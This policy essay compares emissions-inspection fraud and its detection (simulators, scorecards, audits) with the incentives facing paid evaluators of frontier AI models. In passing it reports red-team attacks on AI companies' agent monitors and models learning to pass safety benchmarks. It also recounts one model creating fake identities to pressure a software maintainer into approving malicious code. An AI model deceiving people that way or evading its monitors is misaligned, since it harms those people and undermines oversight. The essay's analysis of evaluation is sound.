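Two American states are giving up emissions inspections without replacing them. New Hampshire repealed its programme in June 2025. Police stopped enforcing it in February 2026, before the federal government had approved the change (Connecticut Public, *EPA takes initial steps to approve end of NH vehicle inspection program*, 2026). The company that ran the programme sued, and a federal judge ruled that the state was violating the Clean Air Act (Tracy, *Elected leaders, AG react to proposed Trump Administration fix*, 2026). In August the EPA (2026) proposed to approve the repeal with conditions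 and said it was working towards a final decision by the end of the year.

The state's main argument is that its air is already clean. Catherine Beahm, a state regulator, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that modelling showed no excess emissions in the region from ending the tests. Valley News (2026) reported that some experts found the evidence in a draft of the application inconclusive. According to *New Hampshire air quality lawsuit filed over inspections* (Bookman, 2026), a resident with asthma has sued the state, saying that the end of inspections has made her condition worse.

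North Carolina has scaled back emissions testing more gradually. It once tested vehicles in 48 counties and had dropped 29 by 2022. In May 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed to lift the federal requirement in the other 19. The state has met every federal air standard for ten years. It expects drivers to save nearly $20 million a year. Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, would keep testing under state law.

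The state may have ended inspections in the wrong counties first. *Costly Inspections and Limited Abatement* (Giguere, 2017) compared the 29 counties that were due to lose inspections with the 19 that would keep them. The 29 were more rural, and car owners there drove more and broke the rules more often. Giguere concluded that the state would gain more by keeping inspections in those 29 and ending them in the other 19.

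Neither state's official case depends on whether its inspectors were honest. The federal test for ending inspections is whether the air will still meet the standards without them, not whether they are worth their cost. Pollution below the legal limit can still harm people, so a state could pass the test and be worse off for ending a programme that worked. A state could also fail the test and have to keep a programme that didn't work. Western Caucus' *State Emissions Authority Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would repeal the federal requirement and leave the decision to each state.

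## Auditing, scoring and penalising inspectors

An authority that doesn't want to give each town to one firm can let vehicle owners keep choosing between competing stations and make cheating riskier. A station profits from leniency only if the extra business is worth more than the expected penalty. In the two-station game, a large enough penalty keeps both stations honest.

California has used this approach for decades and now has more than 8,000 competing stations. The Bureau of Automotive Repair estimates that if every station performed as well as the best ones, emissions of smog-forming gases from cars and light trucks would fall by 44 tons a day, or about 12 per cent. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that cars on the road would then fail as rarely as they do at stations, and some cars will always develop faults between inspections.

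### Sealing the test

For cars from model year 2000 onwards, California's equipment leaves the inspector little to falsify by hand. According to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Proposed Decision* (2026) on a station called ANJ Smog Check, the inspector scans the car's identification number and connects a device to its diagnostic port. The software sets the steps and displays the result, and it needs a continuous internet connection to the Bureau's database.

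Since May 2023, inspectors have also had to scan their palms before and after each plug-in test, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Decision* (2026) on another station, Clean Air Smog. The scan stops inspectors from lending out their access codes. Bureau staff had earlier seen an unlicensed person do two tests at Clean Air Smog with the owner's code. But the scan doesn't identify the car being tested, and the Bureau later accused the station of faking tests between December 2023 and August 2024, when the scanners were already in use.

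Cameras can show whether the right car is in the bay, if somebody watches the recordings. They are less useful against a simulator, a small device that imitates a car's computer. An investigator in the Clean Air Smog case testified that inspectors can easily hide one in a drawer or backpack. Maryland, Ohio, Oregon and the District of Columbia let motorists test their own cars at kiosks with cameras, but the Bureau of Automotive Repair notes that people still worry about substitute cars and simulators at these kiosks.

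### Ordinary visits and covert audits

Officials can also visit stations. Bureau staff visited ANJ Smog Check several times and "passed" it, with reminders to follow the manual. They passed it again on 30 October 2024. The judge in the case found that the owner had issued two fraudulent certificates by then and issued eight more over the next three months. Officials can check the equipment and paperwork on such visits, but an inspector is unlikely to cheat in front of them.

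Covert audits avoid this problem. New York investigators went undercover at four stations and arrested four inspectors in August 2011, accusing them of certifying more than 7,000 untested vehicles. According to Automotive Fleet's *Four New York Motor Vehicle Inspectors Face Felony Charges* (2011), the inspectors allegedly charged $60 to $100 to substitute another car's data. A lawful inspection cost $37.

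Covering a whole state would take many covert audits. Suppose a dishonest station is wary and helps only one stranger in ten. One covert visit has a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and officials would need 22 visits to raise that to 90 per cent. Across 8,000 stations, that comes to 176,000 visits. Regulators therefore need a way to choose which stations to audit.

### How California scores its stations

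California has scored its stations since 2013 through a voluntary certification programme called STAR. One of its measures, the similar-vehicle failure rate, compares how many cars a station fails with how many the Bureau would expect it to fail, based on the results of similar cars across the state.

Take a busy station that tests 1,500 cars in a quarter. If similar cars fail 8 per cent of the time statewide, the station should record 120 failures. It records 60:

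60 ÷ 120 = 50 per cent

That is the current minimum, so the station still qualifies. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR program Updates* records that the minimum was 75 per cent until July 2022. Under the old rule, the station would have needed 90 failures.

Bad luck can't explain a result this low. By chance alone, the number of failures would normally stay within about 20 of the expected 120. Even an average-sized station, with about 375 tests and 30 expected failures a quarter, would have well under a 1 per cent chance of recording 15 or fewer. The Bureau of Automotive Repair also makes allowance for small samples. One inspector's score card shows a failure rate of 4.32 per cent against a minimum of 4.90, with a note that there was too little data to confirm the shortfall.

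A more serious weakness is that the expected number comes from other stations' results, and those stations are lenient too. The Bureau's roadside survey implied that stations pass between 22 and 42 per cent of the cars they should fail. If so, 120 expected failures correspond to between 154 and 207 cars that should fail. A station that fails only 60 can still be certified, even though it passes 61 to 71 per cent of the cars it should fail.

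STAR also counts skipped checks, restarted tests and aborted tests. On the Bureau of Automotive Repair score cards, an inspector may abort tests up to 1.25 times as often as the average for similar vehicles.

None of these short-term measures identifies fraud, according to the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Best practices for improving STAR scores*. The Bureau relies instead on the follow-up pass rate, which measures how the cars a station certified do at their next inspection, usually two years later. Suppose the station in the example eventually certifies all 1,500 cars, and 8 per cent of similar cars fail their next inspection. The Bureau would expect 120 failures. If half of the 60 cars that the station wrongly passed fail, and the rest of the 1,500 fail at the expected rate, there will be about 145.

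The Bureau converts the comparison into a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means that the cars later passed more often than expected, after allowing for make, model, age and mileage. The current thresholds appear in the Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR Certification*:

- To join, a station needs a score of at least 0.40 for every inspector. Inspectors without a score are acceptable if the station itself has 0.40.
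- The Bureau may suspend the certification of a station that hires an inspector with a score below 0.40.
- It may also suspend a station that keeps an inspector with a score below 0.10.

A new station has no score, so it can join only by employing an inspector whose score is at least 0.40. A good record therefore helps an inspector get hired, and a bad one still counts against them after they change jobs.

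Losing STAR certification is expensive. Only STAR stations may certify *directed vehicles*, which are mostly cars from before 2000 and newer cars that the state thinks likely to fail. By the Bureau of Automotive Repair's count, directed vehicles accounted for 3.8 million of the 11.3 million first tests in 2025, and for 40 per cent of the first tests at STAR stations. An average station that lost its certification would lose that 40 per cent, and the Bureau would not have to prove fraud at a hearing.

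### Have the scores made stations stricter?

The Bureau calls STAR effective because cars certified by stations with scores of 0.9 or more fail roadside tests less often. This suggests that the scores can identify good stations, but it doesn't show that any station became stricter to raise its score.

The scores may also be worse predictors than they once seemed. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's previous report gave roadside failure rates of 13 to 41 per cent, depending on the station's score. When reviewers at the University of California, Riverside, asked why the rates in the 2026 report were so much lower, the Bureau replied that it had switched from using each station's score at the time of writing to using the score that applied when the car was tested. The old scores could include failures that happened after the roadside test, so some of their apparent predictive power probably came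 from later information.

STAR certification hardly separates good stations from bad ones. The average follow-up score is 0.479 at STAR stations and 0.477 at the others. The Bureau told the reviewers that the gap is small because the comparison includes few stations outside STAR (766, against 2,866 in the programme). But having fewer stations makes their average less precise, without pulling it towards the STAR average.

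Many STAR stations also score below the entry level. According to the Bureau's figures, 41.5 per cent of inspected vehicles went to stations with scores below 0.40, and 83 per cent went to STAR stations, so at least 24 per cent must have gone to STAR stations with scores below 0.40. This is possible because a station can qualify on its inspectors' scores instead of its own, and scores change after a station joins.

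Inspectors' scores can change a great deal. One inspector's score card shows 0.07, 0.39, 0.63 and 0.24 in four successive half-years. The inspector may have become much better and then worse, but random variation seems at least as likely.

California's stations seem to have become stricter overall. The gap between the roadside and station failure rates has narrowed, which by the simple formula used earlier implies that the share of failing cars that stations pass fell from about 63 per cent in 2018 to 50 per cent in 2025. The timing fits better with a wave of licence revocations, which peaked between 2018 and 2020, than with STAR, which had already been running for five years in 2018. However, the pandemic and changes in which cars the Bureau tested at the roadside make the trend hard to interpret.

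The Bureau could test the effect of the scores with its own records. If stations adjust how many vehicles they fail in order to reach the minimum score, those that scored just above 75 per cent should have scored lower after the minimum dropped from 75 to 50 per cent.

The 2026 report recommends tightening the criteria and publicising station scores. Tighter criteria would help, but publicity could backfire, because owners of dirty cars could use low follow-up scores to find lenient stations.

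### Improving a score dishonestly

A station that has failed 50 cars when it needs 60 can make up the difference by failing ten clean ones. The owners come back, pass the retest and probably never learn why their cars failed the first time. The station would lose some customers, but it could fail strangers' cars and keep passing its regulars' dirty ones. The follow-up score offers some protection, since those dirty cars will still tend to fail at their next inspection.

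That protection depends on who does the next inspection. A technician on the trade forum iATN complains that failing a car you certified last time improves your similar-vehicle rate but hurts your follow-up score. If that is right, inspectors have a reason to pass a returning customer's car again, whatever its condition. If the owner goes to a different lenient station, the first station's mistake stays hidden too. The Bureau could reduce both problems by giving more weight to follow-up tests at other stations with good records, or by sending a random sample of certified cars to a station of its choice.

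### Fraud in the plug-in test

The follow-up score is also slow, so regulators need to find fraud in the test itself. The method of fraud changed in March 2015, when California moved newer cars to the plug-in test, which doesn't sample exhaust. Inspectors began to substitute diagnostic data instead of exhaust. Californians call this *clean plugging*, which the California Code of Regulations defines as generating the readings from a substitute vehicle's diagnostic system "or another source".

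The other source is often a simulator. Federal prosecutors charged 12 people with using a device called the OBDNator to pass polluting cars between October 2015 and March 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *12 members smog inspection cheating ring indicted*, the inspector plugged the state's equipment into the device instead of the car, and the scheme began seven months after the new test did.

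The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Decision* (2026) on a station called TJ Smog describes how three pieces of data from a car's computer can reveal a substitute car. The computer stores the car's identification number, and both the protocol it uses to communicate and the number of data values it reports depend on the model. Suppose an inspector records a test of a 2005 pickup. If similar pickups use one protocol and report 20 values, but the test recorded another protocol and 38 values, the inspector probably plugged the cable into a different vehicle.

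A well-programmed simulator can copy all three, so the Bureau added a check that is harder to imitate. During some tests, the software prompts the inspector to raise the engine speed while it records readings from several sensors. In a real engine these readings change together, so they show whether a real engine is producing the data. They don't affect whether the car passes. The table compares what investigators said they would expect with what they found at two stations.

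| As engine speed rises | Real engine | ANJ Smog Check | Clean Air Smog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | Opens | Opened, closed, opened again | Not described |
| Air flow into the engine | Rises | Fell | Did not change |
| Pressure in the intake manifold | Falls | Rose | Did not change |
| Ignition timing | Changes | Not described | Did not change |

A better simulator could presumably model an engine well enough to pass this check too. The Bureau would then need another check, such as flagging tests that take an unreasonably short time, which its 2026 report proposes.

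### Two cases from 2026

Such data can prove fraud, as in the ANJ case. The station held STAR certification and was not allowed to do repairs. After a hearing in June 2026, the judge found that the owner had used a simulator on ten cars between August 2024 and January 2025. The owner objected that nobody had seen a simulator being used or found one, and that electronic systems produce anomalies. But the investigator's explanation of how an engine behaves, which the owner had not rebutted, persuaded the judge, who proposed revoking all the licences. By then the owner had closed the station and left the trade.

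A follow-up score could hardly have identified this station in time, because cars certified in August 2024 would not normally be due for another inspection until August 2026, two months after the hearing.

In the case against Clean Air Smog, the Bureau presented ten suspicious tests as examples, and its investigator testified to a "couple hundred" more. The best evidence concerned two cars that had failed an earlier inspection. Their sensors had responded normally to engine speed during the failed tests, but the readings stayed flat when the cars passed at Clean Air Smog. The station's lawyer suggested that slow communication might have caused the flat readings, but the investigator had never seen it do so.

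The investigation took 25 hours of staff time and cost $2,574, so this kind of case is cheap to investigate. But it takes a long time to resolve. The last of the ten tests took place in August 2024, and the decision took effect 19 months later. In the TJ Smog case, which concerned 15 certificates, the delay was more than two years. A station can keep inspecting cars in the meantime.

### How much a cheat stands to lose

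The California Health and Safety Code requires the state to revoke the licence of anyone who fraudulently certifies vehicles. From 2016 to 2025, the Bureau filed 1,534 cases based on test data alone. They led to 1,356 revocations, 139 suspensions and 258 probations. There are more outcomes than cases, presumably because one case can cover both a station's licence and its inspectors' licences.

The Bureau files few cases relative to the estimated amount of cheating. It filed 190 data-only cases in 2024 and 2025. If stations wrongly passed 380,000 vehicles in those two years, the low end of the earlier estimate, there was one case for every 2,000 of them. But the Bureau seems to reach some very busy stations, since stations with suspended or revoked licences had certified about 13 per cent of all the vehicles inspected.

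Criminal penalties vary widely. The New York inspectors faced up to seven years in prison and fines of $15,000 per certificate. KSL's *third of 4 auto shop employees accused of giving fake emissions tests* reports that a Utah court sentenced one employee to 18 months of probation and ordered the employee to pay a little over $700. At the prices alleged in New York, an inspector could earn that back with at most about a dozen fake tests.

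In January 2026, the Justice Department said it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostics but would still bring civil cases, Guthrie reported in The Trucker. The policy may not cover inspection fraud, since the OBDNator charges were for conspiracy and false statements.

### When every station cheats

Chile has many of these tools, but pass rates still rose when a new firm arrived. Stations send their data live, and officials visit about once a week. Barahona and colleagues describe enforcement as already intensive, but the visit reports they analysed mostly cover service and equipment and contain little about whether a car should have passed.

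Chile's penalties are severe but rare. It cancelled three concessions in ten years, which is a risk of about 0.5 per cent a year when measured against the 59 concessions that the ministry tendered between 2013 and 2024. Even if a cancellation cost a firm ten years of profit, the expected loss would be only 5 per cent of a year's profit. In the two-station example, the expected penalty had to be at least 25 per cent to keep a station honest. The calculation is rough because it ignores lesser sanctions and applies the same risk to every firm, although firms that cheat run a higher risk than honest ones. Barahona and colleagues doubt that the government could credibly impose anything harsher than cancellation, so it would have to catch more firms to raise the expected penalty.

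Comparing stations with one another won't reveal cheating if they all cheat. If every station in a region starts passing half of its failing cars, the expected number of failures also halves, so a station that records 60 failures when it should record 120 still scores 100 per cent. Barahona and colleagues cite research on vehicle manufacturers suggesting that enforcement weakens when firms break the rules in similar ways, partly because no firm stands out. To set the expected number, a regulator needs some results that stations can't influence, such as those from roadside tests or covert cars.

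Mexico City is another reason not to rely on equipment alone, since most of its centres seem to have sold passes in 2003 despite having approved machines. In 2016, federal rules against corruption at the centres added the plug-in test for newer cars in the capital's region, and the government made the rules permanent the following year. Oliva's records end long before 2016, so they can't show whether bribery then declined. In California, the same change of test led to a new kind of fraud within months.

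Even California now has doubts about competition for inspecting its oldest cars. The state has authorised the Bureau of Automotive Repair to set up a contracted network to inspect models from 1995 and earlier, and the Bureau is asking the public and the industry how to design it. The Bureau expects that this could reduce substitute testing and two other frauds that depend on the older tests. Newer cars, the great majority, would stay with the competing stations.

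## How paid AI evaluation resembles vehicle inspection and how it differs

Private vehicle inspectors that compete for customers earn their income from the people whose cars they test. Organisations that test AI models for developers get their money in several ways, and one of the best known takes no money from the companies it assesses.

### Who tests the models, and who pays

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to METR, donations pay for nearly all its work, and it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations from employees of the leading developers, but it accepts large amounts of free use of the developers' models. Its backers include the British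 government's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In an August 2026 notice in its *Updates*, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

Apollo Research, which also tests models for dangerous behaviour, generally charges its clients a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the outcome, as well as any other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a client from working on that client's evaluation. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has also recommended a grant of $2,178,700 to Apollo.

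The ban on outcome-based fees is sensible, but an evaluator paid a flat fee still wants repeat business, just as a smog station owner does.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and cited fast-growing demand for its evaluations. It was also setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If a developer under evaluation bought that software, Apollo would be in much the same position as a garage that both tests and repairs cars.

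Accenture, a large consultancy, is the clearest case of a commercial evaluator that the developer picks and pays. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the arrangement in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack the models to find weaknesses and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also Anthropic's customer, with the largest corporate deployment of its programming tool, Claude Code.

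Government institutes also test models, but they don't risk losing a fee from the developer. The developer decides which private evaluators get access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and mentions early talks with several more. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

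### Access, publication and release

A developer has power even over evaluators it doesn't pay, because nobody outside the company can study an unreleased model or internal records without its permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about how this affects an assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

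The pilot agreements did not require METR to submit its evaluation reports for the company's approval, as some earlier agreements had. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. But any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the private information about itself that METR would use. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned the redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

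A car that fails its inspection can't lawfully stay on the road for long, but none of these published arrangements gives the evaluator similar power over a model. A bad result can delay a release only if the developer decides to act on it or a government steps in. Some evaluations take place before release, including METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. Others aren't tied to a release, such as METR's review, published on 5 November, of the risks from models that Anthropic had in mid-July.

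### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's largest published assessment of a single developer shows how much control a client can have without paying a fee. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

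METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

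Readers can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

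Anthropic also controlled part of what METR examined. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

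None of this seems to have made METR's main findings flattering. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

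The redactions therefore did more to keep readers from checking the verdict than to soften it. A vehicle programme would have the same problem if owners could black out the exhaust readings and publish only the certificate. The inspector might still be honest, but without the readings Oliva could not have detected donor cars.

Redaction isn't always this damaging. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, there were five redactions. METR commented on each and judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from the missing passages. The November assessment went deeper into the company's research, where a developer has more to hide from competitors.

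### Six conditions side by side

In vehicle inspection, leniency depends on several conditions that may or may not hold for AI.

| Condition | Vehicle emissions inspection | Testing of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The payer prefers a pass | Almost always | Often in public; less so in private |
| The harm falls on others | Nearly all of it | Much of it, but the developer suffers too |
| The tester has discretion | Some, within a fixed procedure | A great deal |
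| The client can switch | Easily, where stations compete | Yes, among a few evaluators; it may also refuse access |
| Others can check the result later | Yes, by retesting the car | Only with access to the model and the evidence |
| A lenient tester faces penalties | Yes, though regulators catch few | Mainly damage to its reputation |

The comparison best fits a commercial evaluator such as Accenture. Donors or taxpayers fund METR and the government institutes, but the rows on discretion, later checks and refused access also apply to METR.

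### When a developer wants to find faults

Some faults in an AI model can harm its developer, as failing brakes endanger a car's owner, while others mainly harm other people, as a dirty exhaust does. A weakness that lets a model evade its monitors can hurt the developer's business, so the developer has good reason to pay for a strict test.

Some developers do want such tests. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A member of Anthropic's staff initiated the project, which found several new vulnerabilities. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, though METR hasn't verified this.

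But a developer can want a harsh private report, which helps its engineers, and a mild public one, which may reach customers, investors and regulators. It can get both more easily if it is allowed to redact findings or withdraw quietly. A developer's enthusiasm for finding bugs is therefore only weak evidence that it will welcome a published verdict against a model it wants to sell.

The stakes would also rise if a release required a pass. The developer's θ, its expected cost of failing, could then be far larger than any car owner's. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and a failure would hold it back for 30 days at a cost of $10 million a day. Then

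θ = 0.2 × 30 × $10 million = $60 million

These numbers are invented, but even a much smaller θ could exceed an evaluator's whole fee. At present a bad report doesn't automatically stop anything, so developers have less to gain from a lenient evaluator. Good behaviour now is therefore weak evidence of how evaluators would behave if their signature were worth $60 million to the client.

Developers bear more of the harm than car owners do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. They lost time in a competitive industry as a result. But if people lost control of a powerful AI system, nearly all the damage would fall on people outside the company. A developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own losses are a poor guide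 to how careful it should be.

### No agreed pass mark

AI evaluators have nothing like the fixed steps and numerical limits of a smog test. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that somebody could clearly verify or falsify. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what evaluators who work inside companies may see or how they should report it.

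Without an official procedure, leniency is hard even to define. An evaluator decides which tasks to set and how long to spend trying to draw out a model's abilities. The evaluator could stop after two weeks when a third week might have revealed something dangerous, and nobody could point to a rule it had broken.

The November assessment shows how lenient an evaluator could be without falsifying any numbers. Its estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so an evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have accurately reported a result near the low end and left out the range. METR published the range, so readers can see that the choice of method matters.

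### One client in five

An average Californian station does about 1,300 tests a year, so one customer accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of its business. There are far fewer developers of leading AI models than car owners, so an evaluator that specialises in testing those models may have only a handful of clients. If it has five clients that pay equal amounts, losing one cuts its revenue by 20 per cent.

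If it had been making a profit of 10 per cent, it would now be losing money:

before: revenue 100 − costs 90 = profit of 10

after: revenue 80 − costs 90 = loss of 10

It could restore the profit only by cutting staff or finding another client, and experienced evaluators are hard to replace.

Suppose a harsh report raised the chance of losing a client by 16 percentage points, as a failed inspection did in Hubbard's model. If that client provided 20 per cent of the evaluator's revenue, the evaluator would expect to lose 3.2 per cent of its revenue from one report. The same calculation gives about 0.01 per cent for the average smog station. The Fresno figure may be far from right for AI developers, but even a 1-point increase would give an expected loss of 0.2 per cent, still many times the station's.

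A big consultancy is less exposed, because evaluating one developer is a small part of its business. But Accenture, for example, could have more to lose from harming its wider relationship with Anthropic than from losing the evaluation contract. The hope of further sales seems to have swayed the monitors in Short and Toffel's review in a similar way.

A developer can also benefit from a choice of evaluators without dismissing any of them. Suppose three honest evaluators each have an independent 60 per cent chance of reaching an unfavourable verdict on a borderline model. A developer that hires all three and publishes the best report has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent, chance of a favourable one. If it hires one and must publish, the chance is 40 per cent. A right to withdraw silently gives a developer the same opportunity, even if every evaluator is honest.

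METR has no revenue to lose when a company leaves, but it would lose access, and with it much of what its donors are paying for. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written on METR's behalf, elizabethbarnes describes competing directly with the developers for talent. An employee who hopes to work for a developer one day also has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it, whereas smog inspectors rarely hope to be hired by the owners of the cars they test.

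### Too few results to score

California can score a station because it can compare hundreds of the station's results with those of similar cars. *Updates* lists only eight pieces of work on particular companies' models and systems between January and early November 2026. Two were evaluations before release, two were attacks on monitoring systems, and four were reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. They addressed different questions, so combining them into a failure rate would make little sense.

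An authority would learn very little about an evaluator's leniency from even eight identical tests. If one model in ten deserves to fail, an honest evaluator would still have a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of passing all eight. The chance of an unbroken run of passes would fall below 5 per cent only after 29 tests. At eight tests a year, the authority would have to wait more than three and a half years to become suspicious, and by then the models and the tests would have changed.

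In one way, AI models should be easier to recheck than cars. A stored model doesn't wear out, and a second evaluator can test an exact copy of the model the first one tested. Much of the dispute over roadside surveys, which concerns late repairs and variable engines, would not arise. But the developer has to supply the copy, as well as the internal records behind an assessment like METR's.

Members of the public can test a released model, and government institutes sometimes find serious problems. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude Mythos 5, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, created fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Such a finding could embarrass an evaluator that had called the model safe, but it would prove leniency only if the evaluator should have caught the problem with the access and time it had.

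### Reputation in place of a licence

California can revoke a dishonest vehicle inspector's licence. An AI evaluator that tells no outright lie can lose its reputation, but it faces little risk of a similar penalty, because a regulator can hardly punish it for departing from standards that don't exist.

That may be a stronger restraint than it would be for a garage. METR's assessments appear under its own name, and other specialists read them closely enough to compare a company's public wording with what METR saw in private. Nobody writes publicly about a single smog certificate. An evaluator known for easy passes would also be less useful to a developer, because a report that experts don't believe won't reassure anybody. Car owners don't have this worry, because the registration office accepts a certificate from the most lenient station in town just as it accepts one from the strictest.

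This protection could weaken if governments began to require outside evaluation. A developer that only needs a signature would no longer care whether experts respected the evaluator. The protection is also weaker when most of the report is secret. Expert readers noticed the gap between Anthropic's public and private claims because METR was able to write about it.

METR's recent record supports the more hopeful view. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the report's use of a staff survey, including the sample size and the framing of the questions. Anthropic still let METR in for the eleven-week assessment that August, and in October it announced that a METR team was getting access comparable to an employee's.

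This case involves only one developer and one evaluator, and the evaluator charges nothing. Anthropic had also just publicly promised stronger outside assessment, so dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad. Still, the evaluator got more access after a strict report, the opposite of what happened to the Californian garages that failed cars.

### Carmakers and the firms that test new models

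Paid AI evaluation resembles the approval of new car models more closely than it resembles inspections at a neighbourhood garage. Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority has to approve the design. Most countries appoint *technical services*, specialist organisations that run the tests, and the carmaker pays them directly. One approval covers every car built to that design. The clients are large companies that come back with each new model, as AI developers do.

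A car approved in one EU country can be sold in all the others, so carmakers have a reason to seek approval where the tests are most lax.

AutoInformed's *Swedish Government Leaves Vehicle Inspection Intervals Intact* describes the European Commission's proposal to reform this system. The Commission made the proposal in January 2016, four months after Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. It wanted to end the direct financial link between carmakers and technical services because that link could make testing less independent. Independent auditors would check the technical services regularly, and national authorities would review one another's work.

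The Commission also wanted its own powers to suspend technical services that applied the rules too loosely, test cars already on the market, order recalls and impose fines. The EU adopted an amended version of the proposal in 2018.

The proposal shows that regulators took the conflict of interest seriously, but it doesn't measure how much leniency the payments caused. Volkswagen's software would have deceived an honest tester too. Carmakers paying their testers and products detecting the test are separate problems, and changing who pays fixes only the first. Spot checks on the road help with both, because neither the carmaker nor its software can easily prepare for them.

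AI evaluators may face the second problem too. Cotra points out that when a model does well on safety benchmarks, it's hard to tell whether training has made it safer or merely taught it to do well on the benchmarks. The nearest equivalent of a road test would be to examine how models behave in ordinary use after release. A road test can enforce a legal emissions limit, but an authority that wanted to copy the European reform for AI would first have to decide what counts as a failure.

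### Looking for a lenient evaluator

There seems to be no published case of an AI evaluator clearing a dangerous model to keep a client, or of a developer dropping an evaluator for being too strict. Anthropic hired Accenture but also kept METR and widened METR's access, so that hire isn't such a case.

The closest thing to direct evidence is METR's own account of the pilot in spring 2026. METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller judgements. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

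Leaving out a claim that can't be defended is ordinary good practice, so this is mild compared with selling passes for $20. The reluctance to compare companies matters more, because a reader deciding which developer to trust would want that comparison. METR had no fee at stake. If the need for access alone can influence such choices, an evaluator that also needs the client's money will probably feel more pressure, though it may never say so publicly.

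The lack of known cases shouldn't reassure anyone much, because a company can leave an assessment without announcing it and outsiders can't see confidential evidence. AI testing has no equivalent of California's roadside survey. A government institute could provide one by retesting a sample of the models that paid evaluators had assessed, with the same questions and access, and publishing how often its verdicts differed from theirs.

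## Paying AI evaluators without letting developers choose them

Vehicle owners who can choose their inspector tend to get lenient inspections. The first laws on outside evaluation of AI also let developers choose their evaluator, but regulators have not yet written most of the detailed rules. They have to settle who selects the evaluator, who pays it, what else it may sell, how many evaluators to license and how to check their work. A group of developers setting up its own scheme would have to settle the same questions.

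### Who selects the evaluator

Illinois has the first American law that requires such audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), from 1 January 2028 each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the state's AI safety act. Much of the audit checks whether the developer follows a safety framework it wrote itself. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

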